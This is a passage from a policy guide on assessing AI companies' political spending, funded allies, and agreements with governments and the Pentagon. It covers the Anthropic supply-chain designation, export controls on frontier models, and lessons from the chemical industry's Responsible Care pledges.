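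This restriction has some value because it gives outsiders a specific promise to check. But money is interchangeable, so if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's public education work, other donors' money can go to elections. Public First Action gave $1 million to its super PACs on 24 February, twelve days after the news of Anthropic's first gift. The timing is consistent with that gift freeing other money for elections, but also with the primaries in Texas and North Carolina the following week, in which the network was backing candidates. The nonprofit's accounts would show whether it could have afforded the transfer without Anthropic's money.

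### Why the totals disagree

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest widely used figure for gifts. It says that AI developers, executives and investors have given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. Adding up the gifts with a name attached gives a much lower total:

- $75 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans to Leading the Future
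- $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action
- $3.15 million from Amodei and five other Anthropic employees to Public First's super PACs

That is about $118 million, which leaves at least $62 million unexplained. Smaller donors and committees outside the two networks will account for some of the difference. The most likely explanation for most of it is that Campaign Legal Center used Leading the Future's own total. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, and adding Anthropic's $40 million brings that to more than $180 million.

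If so, the figure depends on what Leading the Future counted as raised. Its super PACs have disclosed $80.8 million. The other $59 million or so could be gifts to Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose them, or pledges donors never paid. Brockman's decision shows that expected money doesn't always arrive. So "over $180 million" is a reasonable estimate of what the industry gave or promised, but outsiders can confirm only about two-thirds of it.

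AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to Stan. The "$250 million election" in White's headline includes cryptocurrency industry money, which makes up roughly two-thirds of the total.

All these totals leave out the biggest donor in the midterms, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he contributed more than $400 million, about five times what the AI super PACs spent. Musk has many other reasons to give, so calling it all AI money would be wrong. But an official assessing an alliance with xAI should record his contributions, just as an official assessing OpenAI should record the Brockmans' gifts.

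Meta gave $1 million to the committee that paid for Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own. In 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, as much as they gave to Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early spending on the administration produced clear "returns" in policy. The timing is consistent with that, but Trump had campaigned against regulating AI, so the gifts may have bought access to an administration that already agreed with the donors.

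Lobbying also needs its own entry. Fortune (2026) reported that big technology companies, especially the newer AI companies, were spending more on it than ever.

### Does spending in favour of regulation pass more easily?

The two networks differ most on the first of the seven criteria, whether their stated purpose would benefit the public. Public First's aim is closer to what voters tell pollsters they want, since large majorities favour independent safety standards and think the government has done too little. There is also a real case that Leading the Future's aim would benefit the public. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and help China. Small developers would probably gain most from a single law. Whether the public would gain depends on its contents, because a national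 framework with few protections would override state laws that have more.

But polls are of limited use for judging Public First. A voter who wants "safety standards" hasn't chosen which models the standards cover, who does the testing or what it costs. Those details determine how much a rule favors one developer over another, and a donor's staff will be discussing them with legislators. Critics cited in White's tracker suggest that Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its own business.

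The network that favours regulation does no better on disclosure than its rival. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the nonprofit's total at the end of June, and Anthropic's second gift brings it to more than $100 million. The public can identify the source of roughly half of that at most, mainly because Anthropic announced its own gifts. Leading the Future has disclosed about 58% of the total it claims. The comparison is a little unfair to Public First Action, since much of its money may never be spent on elections, but legislators can't check that either.

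Supporters of Public First reasonably reply that without its money, only one side would be funded. Leading the Future had gathered tens of millions of dollars before its rival existed, and has said openly that it will oppose candidates who favour stricter rules. If nobody could match that money, legislators might drop a popular bill to avoid becoming a target. Transformer warned in the spring that without Anthropic's money, candidates who favoured safety rules could be outspent by even more than expected. On this view, Public First's spending restores some of the influence that the public would otherwise lose to a better-funded minority.

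The offsetting argument is persuasive only until the two sides' spending is equal. In Bores's primary, Public First spent $5 million more than Leading the Future, and that extra money offset nothing. Offsetting can also provoke more spending. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the other network.

Offsetting a rival's spending also doesn't remove the donor's own influence. Suppose two rivals each spend $10 million and have no net effect on the election. Legislators will still know who both donors are, and will probably return their calls sooner than those of a parents' group that spent nothing. Anthropic's restriction weakens the link with individual candidates, but Axios (2026) reports that the company described its second gift as a way to "raise the salience" of the debate. Raising an issue's salience is agenda-setting,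 the channel of influence that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned most often.

The purpose of pro-regulation spending is easier to defend than that of anti-regulation spending, and its size is partly excusable. The same standards should apply to both for disclosure and for the independence of the legislators they help. An assessor should ask donors to both networks which specific provisions they want, and whether any of these would cost the donor more than its competitors.

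### What the November results show

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of federal filings, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it (42%) supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's main AI safety law. Bores was running for the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress and came second to Micah Lasher.

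Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it's hard to credit its money, since its side was outspent. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so New York will send someone to Congress whose view is similar to Bores's on the issue that $21.3 million was supposedly about. Bores's defeat may still have served as a warning to other legislators. But he told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, which suggests it may also have had the opposite effect.

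After the primaries, the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Among candidates in competitive races, it spent the most supporting Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

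Public First's record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, the sponsor of an early state law on AI. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Stan cites Fortune's finding that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

Those losses are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Republicans in general did badly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Donors with other interests also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists the candidate Musk backed in Texas and two billionaires who lost their own races. White counts twelve competitive races with crypto and AI spending that had been called by the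 next morning. The groups' side lost nine of them, but $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was crypto money in Ohio.

The election was also not a clear test of what voters think about AI policy. Curi found that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. The ballot measures are better evidence, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 of them. But those votes were about land, water and electricity bills, and someone can oppose a nearby data centre without having an opinion on tests for new models.

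Win rates are even less informative. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Supporting a sure winner doesn't change who is elected to Congress, so it fails the test of additionality, but it is a cheap way to seek a legislator's goodwill and may work very well.

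For this reason, election results can't show how much influence the money bought. A donor can lose every close race and still have 30 grateful members in safe seats. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune that the spending would certainly affect how members vote, but Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Neither had any votes by the new Congress to base this on. The first good evidence will come when that Congress votes on overriding state AI laws. An assessor could then compare members who received help from Leading the Future with members of the same party, from similar districts, who didn't. The comparison would need to use their positions from before the spending as a baseline, because both networks choose candidates who already agree with them.

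### Allies that take company money

Developers also pay organisations that have members or a reputation of their own. Such a partner may be a front, meaning an organisation that presents itself as independent while its funder decides what it says. Company money alone doesn't make an organisation a front. Many charities would close without corporate donors, and some of them regularly criticise those donors.

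Several signs help to tell the difference:

| What to check | Funded ally | Front |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Existed and worked on the issue before the money came | Appeared shortly before a bill or a vote, with the funder's consultants |
| Members | Know who pays and had a say in accepting it | Signed up to a cause without learning who pays |
| Positions | Sometimes opposes the funder on something that matters | Never departs from the funder's position |
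| Drafting | Its own staff write its proposals and testimony | The funder's lawyers or lobbyists write them |
| Disclosure | Names the funder when it speaks on the subject | Names the funder only when a journalist asks |
| Survival | Would carry on with a smaller programme | Would close |

No single sign is enough, because a new group can be sincere and an old one can change its position when it is offered money. The most reliable sign is probably that a group has disagreed with its funder when it had something to lose, since a front group can easily copy the other signs. If a group has never disagreed with its funder, the assessor should check whether any issue has come up on which their interests conflict.

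The American Federation of Teachers does well on most of these tests. The union is more than a century old, its president approached the companies herself, and it publicly announced the $23 million for its AI training academy. The money comes to less than $5 million a year, and a union with about 1.8 million members could survive without it.

The academy is more exposed to outside influence than the union, because technology companies are paying for it. Teachers could reasonably want to know whether its courses cover the case for keeping chatbots out of a lesson, and who approves the course materials. An assessor could also compare what the union said about AI in schools before July 2025 with what it has said since, particularly on any bill that would cost Microsoft or OpenAI money. Large American unions list the major payments they receive in annual financial reports to the Labor Department,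 so the assessor can check how much of the pledged money has arrived. If the academy has separate accounts, the assessor will need those as well.

OpenAI's work with Common Sense Media in California is a harder case, because it concerns the rules themselves. The two became partners in 2024. They later filed rival proposals for a ballot measure on children's use of AI chatbots, then merged the proposals in January 2026. Common Sense Media easily passes the test of origin, since it had campaigned on children and media for two decades. Its rival proposal also suggests the partnership hadn't stopped it from disagreeing with OpenAI.

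A merged proposal can be a fair compromise or a way to remove the clauses a company fears most. An assessor can compare Common Sense Media's original text with the joint one and ask the organisation to explain each concession. Avoiding an expensive campaign against OpenAI would be a respectable reason for some concessions. A right for parents to sue would be a particularly important clause to check, because without it only the state could enforce the promises.

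The nonprofits attached to the election networks need the same scrutiny. Build American AI runs what it presents as grassroots campaigns against stricter regulation, and White's tracker describes this as framing the industry's agenda as broad public support. The group shares its backers' positions and doesn't name its donors, so it has several signs of a front. Public First Action also keeps most of its donors secret and was founded to fight a particular political battle. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action openly, which counts in the group's favour. So does the group's money from other sources, because it makes control by one company less likely. But the other donors could include people with a large financial stake in Anthropic, and outsiders can't rule that out until the group publishes their names.

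## Judging agreements with governments and armed forces

Election money may buy influence over people who could one day hold office, whereas an agreement with a ministry or an army involves people who already hold it. Such an agreement can leave the state unable to manage without the company, and it can also give the state leverage over the company. An assessor has to check for both, starting with the text of the agreement.

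### What to look for in the text

The table applies the main questions to Britain's memorandum with OpenAI.

| Term | What to find out | Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Can either side go to court over a breach? | No |
| Duties | What must each side do? | They "will" collaborate and look for opportunities; almost everything specific is a "may" |
| Money | Who pays, and can the price change later? | Not mentioned |
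| Data | What can the company see, keep or use for training? | Not mentioned |
| Exclusivity | Can the public body buy from rivals? | Yes |
| Limits on use | Which uses are banned, and who can check? | No bans, only a reference to British safety standards |
| Publication | Can the public read all of it? | Yes |
| End date | When does it lapse or come up for renewal? | None |

The missing terms on data could matter a lot, because DSIT and OpenAI list justice, defence and education among the areas they may work on. Software that sorts court files, for example, would process far more personal information than software that drafts letters. The memorandum is also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so a binding contract can exist alongside it. An assessor who reads only the memorandum may miss such a contract, and should also search contract registers and ask departments for their data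 protection assessments.

### Britain's deals with three developers

Britain has also made agreements with Anthropic and Google. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* notes that the civil service would have access to tools from the three most prominent developers. According to Tech Policy Press, the Anthropic partnership led the government to use the company's models in a smartphone app, which the public can try. Google Cloud agreed to train civil servants for free and to roll out its services across public institutions. Of the three agreements, the OpenAI memorandum covers the widest range of government work and has the fewest specifics.

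The Google deal raises the most questions about competition. A government source told The Guardian that officials had not put it out to tender because no money was changing hands. But Google's rivals might have offered free training too, perhaps with better terms for the years that followed.

Three suppliers should give Britain more bargaining power than one, though this depends on how departments use them. If the tax office can only run one company's model and the courts can only run another's, Britain depends on both companies and has little choice between them.

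The government argues that the OpenAI memorandum could bring investment, better public services and technical information at no cost. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group, called this a "credulous approach" to the industry's sales pitch. Tech Policy Press called it ironic that ministers wanted to build "sovereign AI" on American technology. It predicted that OpenAI's guidance would favour British startups that use its products, and that regulation would become unlikely.

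So far, much less has happened than either side predicted. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported in March that DSIT had held no trials under the memorandum in its first seven months. This comes from the government's reply to a freedom of information request, so it is good evidence, but it covers only trials in one department. The request came from Valliance, an AI consultancy, which may have a commercial interest in showing that government is slow to deliver.

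The investment is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported that OpenAI had apparently announced Stargate UK, its flagship British data centre project, without visiting a key site. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

OpenAI was also among the companies that announced £31 billion of investment alongside a technology agreement between Britain and the United States. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Kirkwood (2026) wrote in October that the agreement had been only partly revived, with talks stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. If Britain gave way on either to save the deal, that concession would count as part of what it gave in exchange for the promised investment.

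The exchange of technical information may be the most valuable part of the memorandum, but it scores poorly on additionality because the developer was already working with the AI Security Institute. The text provides for "expanding the existing partnership" between them. The memorandum has probably done little harm, though the public evidence suggests it has not done much good either.

### How dependence forms

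Free software can still be expensive to leave. In an invented example, a benefits office gives 2,000 caseworkers a developer's AI assistant on these terms:

- The licences are free for two years and then cost £600 per person a year, on a three-year renewal.
- A rival charges £400 per person a year throughout.
- Leaving costs £300,000 for retraining and testing, plus £50,000 for each month of use, because staff keep building templates and links to other systems that somebody would have to rebuild.

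Switching to the rival at renewal would save £200 per person a year, or £1.2 million over three years. The office gains only if leaving costs less than that.

| Months of use | Cost of leaving | Saving over three years | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £0.6 million | £1.2 million | £0.6 million |
| 12 | £0.9 million | £1.2 million | £0.3 million |
| 18 | £1.2 million | £1.2 million | None |
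| 24 | £1.5 million | £1.2 million | −£0.3 million |

After 18 months, refusing the renewal no longer saves money, although the first bill is still six months away. If moving to another supplier takes nine months, the office has to start even earlier, by month 15, to finish before the free period ends. At that point the software costs nothing and is probably popular, so few managers will be thinking about replacing it.

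Over five years the office pays £3.6 million under the free offer, less than the £4 million the rival would have charged, so the offer isn't necessarily a bad deal. The problem comes at the second renewal, after 60 months. By then leaving would cost £3.3 million, so the developer could charge almost £950 per person before the office would save money by switching to a rival that still charges £400.

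The office can best avoid being locked in to a developer before it signs, while the developer is still trying to win the contract. It could ask for a cap on the price at both renewals and insist on file formats that other suppliers' software can read. If those formats halved the monthly increase in the cost of leaving, refusing a renewal would save money until month 36.

Real switching costs are harder to predict. Moving between AI models may be easier than moving between older systems, since staff can give any model much the same written instructions, and AI can do some of the rebuilding. An office can find out how hard switching would be by trying a rival model on real work.

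Such trials need credible rivals, and some people in Britain want more of those rivals to be British. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported a warning in October that Britain would become such a customer unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms. On 2 December, the UK government's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies. The scheme will reduce exit costs only if departments can replace an American product with a British one.

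### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The benefits office is at the mercy of its supplier. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the state applied the pressure.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the best account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was to run for two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

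In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law was not written with the surveillance AI makes possible in mind. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

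Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would cut it off from anyone who worked with the Pentagon and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems. He also suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

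Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from all commercial activity with the company.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement by a think tank close to Trump's movement, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, objected that commanders would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception.

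But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Calling the company a security risk went much further, and it is hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Government agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

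The dispute also shows that the two restrictions could guarantee little. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. If the Pentagon had signed the terms and then broken them, the company might never have found out. A law on AI surveillance, with inspectors who have security clearance, would protect Americans better than a clause that one supplier can't check. Without such a law, the clause still has some value because it would make a breach harder to defend if discovered.

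### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. The company won one and lost the other, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describe.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
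|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld the separate designation by two votes to one |
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, even with good intentions |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
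| Risk that Claude would stop working | Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has it | Anthropic shapes every new version through training |

The courts' answers on the last point are compatible. Anthropic can't switch off the Claude model that an army is already using, but it decides how the next one behaves. The important question is whether the Pentagon could detect a change before relying on the new version. Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that the government's record did not explain why those tests would be insufficient. Lin's argument seems stronger, although judges usually defer to the military on such risks. The appeals court had also refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict.

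In her dissent from the September ruling, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling weakens every developer's bargaining position with the Pentagon. Trade associations supported Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

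On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives defence secretaries "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the designation stays in force while it is. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

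### OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the deal as a contract to provide AI services on classified systems and suggests that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI may have been willing to sign on the same terms anyway.

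OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. Amodei leads a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his memo is a reason to investigate the deal but not a reliable description of it.

To judge whether OpenAI got better protections than Anthropic had asked for, an assessor should find out:

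- whether the contract itself bans any lawful use
- whether OpenAI or the Pentagon controls the safety layer, and whether the Pentagon can demand its removal
- whether anyone outside the Pentagon can see how soldiers and analysts use the model
- what happens to OpenAI if its model refuses an order

A limit built into the model could be stronger than Anthropic's contractual limits because it can work without anyone reporting a breach. But the model may then refuse commanders in the middle of an operation, which is the problem the Pentagon complained about. If the Pentagon accepted such a limit from OpenAI after rejecting Anthropic's terms, its stated reason for excluding Anthropic would be weaker.

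### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The government soon had another means of pressure. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government would see advanced models before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5.

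Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country. This directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, which in theory included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Anthropic responded by blocking everyone's access, and the models did not return until 1 July.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision, and the government had published no threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The earlier dispute also made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

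The danger was real, since Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. The best test of motive is how the government treats a similar model from a company it likes. Such a case arose two weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

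OpenAI also faced a restriction, which counts against the theory that the government was only pursuing a grudge. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic lost models that customers were already using. This difference may be partly because Anthropic's models came first and officials learned from the experience.

### Tests with secret terms

In early August the administration reportedly completed its framework and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Conner also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, so the two pieces should not count as independent opinions. But critics of the government's new role include people with very different politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American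 Innovation, a think tank friendly to technology companies, argues that the voluntary testing programme is really compulsory approval.

There is still a good case for such tests, because a government that examines a model before release can warn hospitals and banks about weaknesses before criminals find them. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the June order as a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order because it provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous. Using such a benchmark would be much better than reacting to one company's report about a competitor.

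None of this requires the whole framework to be secret. Test questions and undisclosed security flaws should stay confidential, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the public could safely know which models need testing, who decides, how long a decision can take, what reasons can justify a delay, how a company can appeal, and how the government chooses the partners who get early access. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets one party's national committee, but not the other's, use a new model before an election.

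Without these rules, the framework fails the minimum for disclosure, however good the tests are, because an outsider can't tell a careful safety decision from a favour or a punishment. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework. The framework is separate from the White House Accord that developers signed in September.

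Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of government access to become "the long-term default", but went along with it to get its model released more widely. That sounds like reluctant consent, and there would be clearer evidence that the framework is voluntary if a developer openly declined and suffered no retaliation.

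The secrecy may also affect Britain. One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, OpenAI might be unable to give the AI Security Institute early access, even if both still wanted it. Any government that relies on an American company's goodwill should therefore ask what the US government can forbid that company to do.

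### When the state owns shares

Some people want governments to own part of the companies as well, so that citizens share in the profits from a technology that may put some of them out of work. According to Kalash, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. The companies could gain too, since giving up a few per cent might be cheaper than stricter regulation or a break-up.

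The government would then be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. A 5% stake in a developer worth $1 trillion, close to Anthropic's valuation in May, would be worth $50 billion. A $1 billion fine would reduce the stake's value by about $50 million, which the government would hardly notice because it would collect the fine. But an order that cut the company's value by 20%, such as a forced break-up or a long delay to a new model, would cost the government $10 billion on paper and bring in nothing. The conflict of interest is therefore greatest when the government is considering the strongest remedies.

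A government stake in only one developer gives officials a reason to favour that developer over its rivals when they award contracts or decide which models to release. The US government already gains when developers do well, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, but it taxes every company at the same rate.

The separate fund and limited voting rights that Kalash recommends would make it harder for ministers to run the company. Ministers would still know what the shares are worth, so Kalash also wants explicit rules against giving the company preferential contracts, exempting it from competition law or automatically rescuing it if it fails. Equal percentage stakes in all the leading developers would reduce the temptation to favour one, though the government might still be lenient with the industry as a whole. A tax on unusually high profits would give the public a share of the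 gains with fewer of these problems.

The Chinese government combines these roles. It supports AI companies with public money, buys their products and, as the James Madison Institute notes, has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. In 2021, state-backed investors that included a fund under China's internet regulator took a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. That stake probably gave the state more control than a 5% stake without votes would have, so an assessor should look at the rights attached to a stake and the owner's other powers over the company.

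The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that American vetting of models could come to resemble China's "very quickly". The similarity is real, because a government that controls a company's access to its market can demand changes unrelated to safety. But American companies can still do much more to resist. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, criticised it publicly, sued it twice and won one of the cases. It also raised money from investors in May, while the designation was in force. A Chinese developer that defied its government would have no independent court to turn to. American developers' freedom to refuse is much less secure than it was in 2025, though, and smaller companies might not survive the same treatment.

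## What voluntary pledges achieved in other industries

AI developers often offer their public partners voluntary commitments, which are published promises that aren't legally binding. Most are too recent for anyone to have measured their results. But chemical, food and alcohol companies have made similar promises for decades, and researchers have compared what followed with what would probably have happened anyway. Assessors can use these findings to form a starting expectation, then adjust it as they get evidence about a particular pledge.

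### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans were already losing confidence in the chemical industry, and in polls the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours that every member had to adopt.

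The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes required companies to have programmes but let them choose their own targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the industry association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

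King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal database where plants must report their emissions. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They found no evidence in either test that the programme sped up the clean-up.

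The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could have truthfully announced a large cut that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

The main weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make joining more attractive to Dow, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the pressure wouldn't directly change that plant's emissions.

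A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey doesn't reduce pollution in Louisiana. The draft, which used fewer plants and mostly measured pollution relative to plant size, found increases of 7–9% in some versions and no effect in others. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

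### The same programme and accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, but the two groups also differed in the kinds of plants they included. After adjusting for these differences and for companies' choice to join, the paper estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

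That estimate is probably too high. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members had about 1.6 accidents per 100 plants a year with the programme in place, so this would be a cut of roughly 30%. The larger estimate is also statistically weak, because chance alone could produce a result that strong almost one time in ten if the programme had no effect. Even a 30% cut in serious accidents would be a considerable achievement for a voluntary programme.

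In slides about their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why the two results differ. An explosion costs a company money in liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers is a fairly cheap way to prevent one. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the pollutants, so a company might gain nothing from the expense.

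The slides also describe peer pressure. Chief executives had to sign annual reports on their companies' performance, and executives from leading companies pressed the laggards at regional meetings. But the reports covered pollution as well as safety, so peer pressure alone can't explain why only safety improved. Peer pressure probably works best when it reminds companies of something already in their interest.

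### What outside certification changed

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry replied to its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and was bringing in outside verification for security. From 2005, every member also had to have independent auditors certify its management system.

Two studies compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so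 the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but set no emissions level. Regulations also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to add.

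Outside audits may still be useful. The industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to the same draft, the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, though other research found little or no link.

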